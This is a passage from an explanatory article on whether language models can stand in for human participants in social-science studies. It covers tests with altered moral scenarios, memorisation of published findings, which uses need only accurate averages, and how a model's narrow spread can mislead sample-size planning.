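| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour → mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |

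Across all 30 scenarios, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points and the models' by 0.42 to 1.25. The correlations between models and people fell from 0.97–0.99 to 0.46–0.64. CENTAUR, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, did about as well as ordinary Llama.

The correlations on the original wording were near-perfect even though the averages did not match. On the item about wrongfully convicted prisoners, GPT-4o-mini's average rating was 1.26 points above the human average. If about half the participants rated the original wording, that gap is nearly eight standard errors from zero.

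All four models are also old, and current ones may well respond differently to a neighbour and a mosquito. The test's design is still useful, because a match on one wording can't show whether a model responds to the meaning or to familiar phrases. More ordinary changes of context can matter too. In a human survey for *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), every kind of contextual change shifted people's judgments of moral dilemmas. The paper suggests that models respond more to explicit practical justifications and less to the emotional cues that influence people.

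Such a test measures how much the gap between the model's average and the human average changes. Suppose new instructions for the dictator game mention that the stranger has just lost a wallet. A new group of 144 people gives 42 points on average and the model gives 34, with the same standard errors as before. The gap (model minus human) has changed by −11 points, from 3 to −8. The standard error of that change is √(5 + 5) ≈ 3.16, so t is about −3.5 and the change is clearly significant. If the researcher had rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, neither average should have moved much. Wu and Dreher recommend testing models on both paraphrased and new scenarios.

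### Results the model may have read

When a test uses familiar wording, the model may also have been trained on the study itself. Thousands of texts describe the dictator game and what people do in it. A model trained on them could give a typical human amount because that amount appeared in its training data. It would not have this help in a game that nobody has published.

Memory of this kind undermines the inference from that one game to other games, though the comparison within the game is still valid because the averages do match. Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers who expect a match to generalise usually have to assume that neither the scenarios they tested nor the related new ones were in the training data. They also cite a review in which only one of 53 studies compared models with people on novel scenarios.

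Peng and colleagues found that the digital twins had probably memorised some results. People tend to stick with a preselected option, which researchers call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a much-cited experiment but none in a newly designed one.

Memorized answers can also make a model's choices differ from people's. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* suggests, but does not test, that models playing well-known games retrieve the textbook solution, which real players often don't choose. Zhang and Ma saw something similar when they asked models how many African countries there are, after showing them an arbitrary number that normally sways people's guesses. The three models for which they give figures answered 54, the correct number, at least 93% of the time.

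The best protection is to use human results that didn't exist when the model was trained. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) could do this for part of the archive of 70 survey experiments described earlier, because many came out after GPT-4's training data ended. To compare averages, a researcher can write new scenarios and collect the human answers before publishing either.

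### Uses that need only the average

Averages are enough for some uses, such as the charity's forecast of total gifts. They are also enough for a campaign that wants to know which of five appeals raises the most money, because the effect of an appeal is a difference between two averages. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the GPT-4 study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, found that the model predicted such effects at least as well as human forecasters did. For these purposes, the model doesn't need the right spread or the right reasons, as long as its averages stay accurate in the new scenario.

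Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. That seems right when researchers use simulations to choose which scenarios or appeals to test on people, because a wrong choice does little harm and will show up in the human data.

Matching the average is not enough for uses that depend on how much people differ. In a University of Michigan interview, Qiaozhu Mei, who helped design the Turing test described above, lists product design, policymaking and education as areas where the models' narrow range of preferences is a limitation. A policy that suits the average person may suit hardly anyone if half the population wants one thing and half wants the opposite.

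Even a pilot study run on the model can go wrong this way if the researcher uses it to plan the sample size. Detecting a 5-point difference between two groups with 80% power takes 64 people per group if the SD is 10, as in the model's answers, but about 363 if it is 24, as in the human answers. With only 64 people per group, the human study would have about 21% power.
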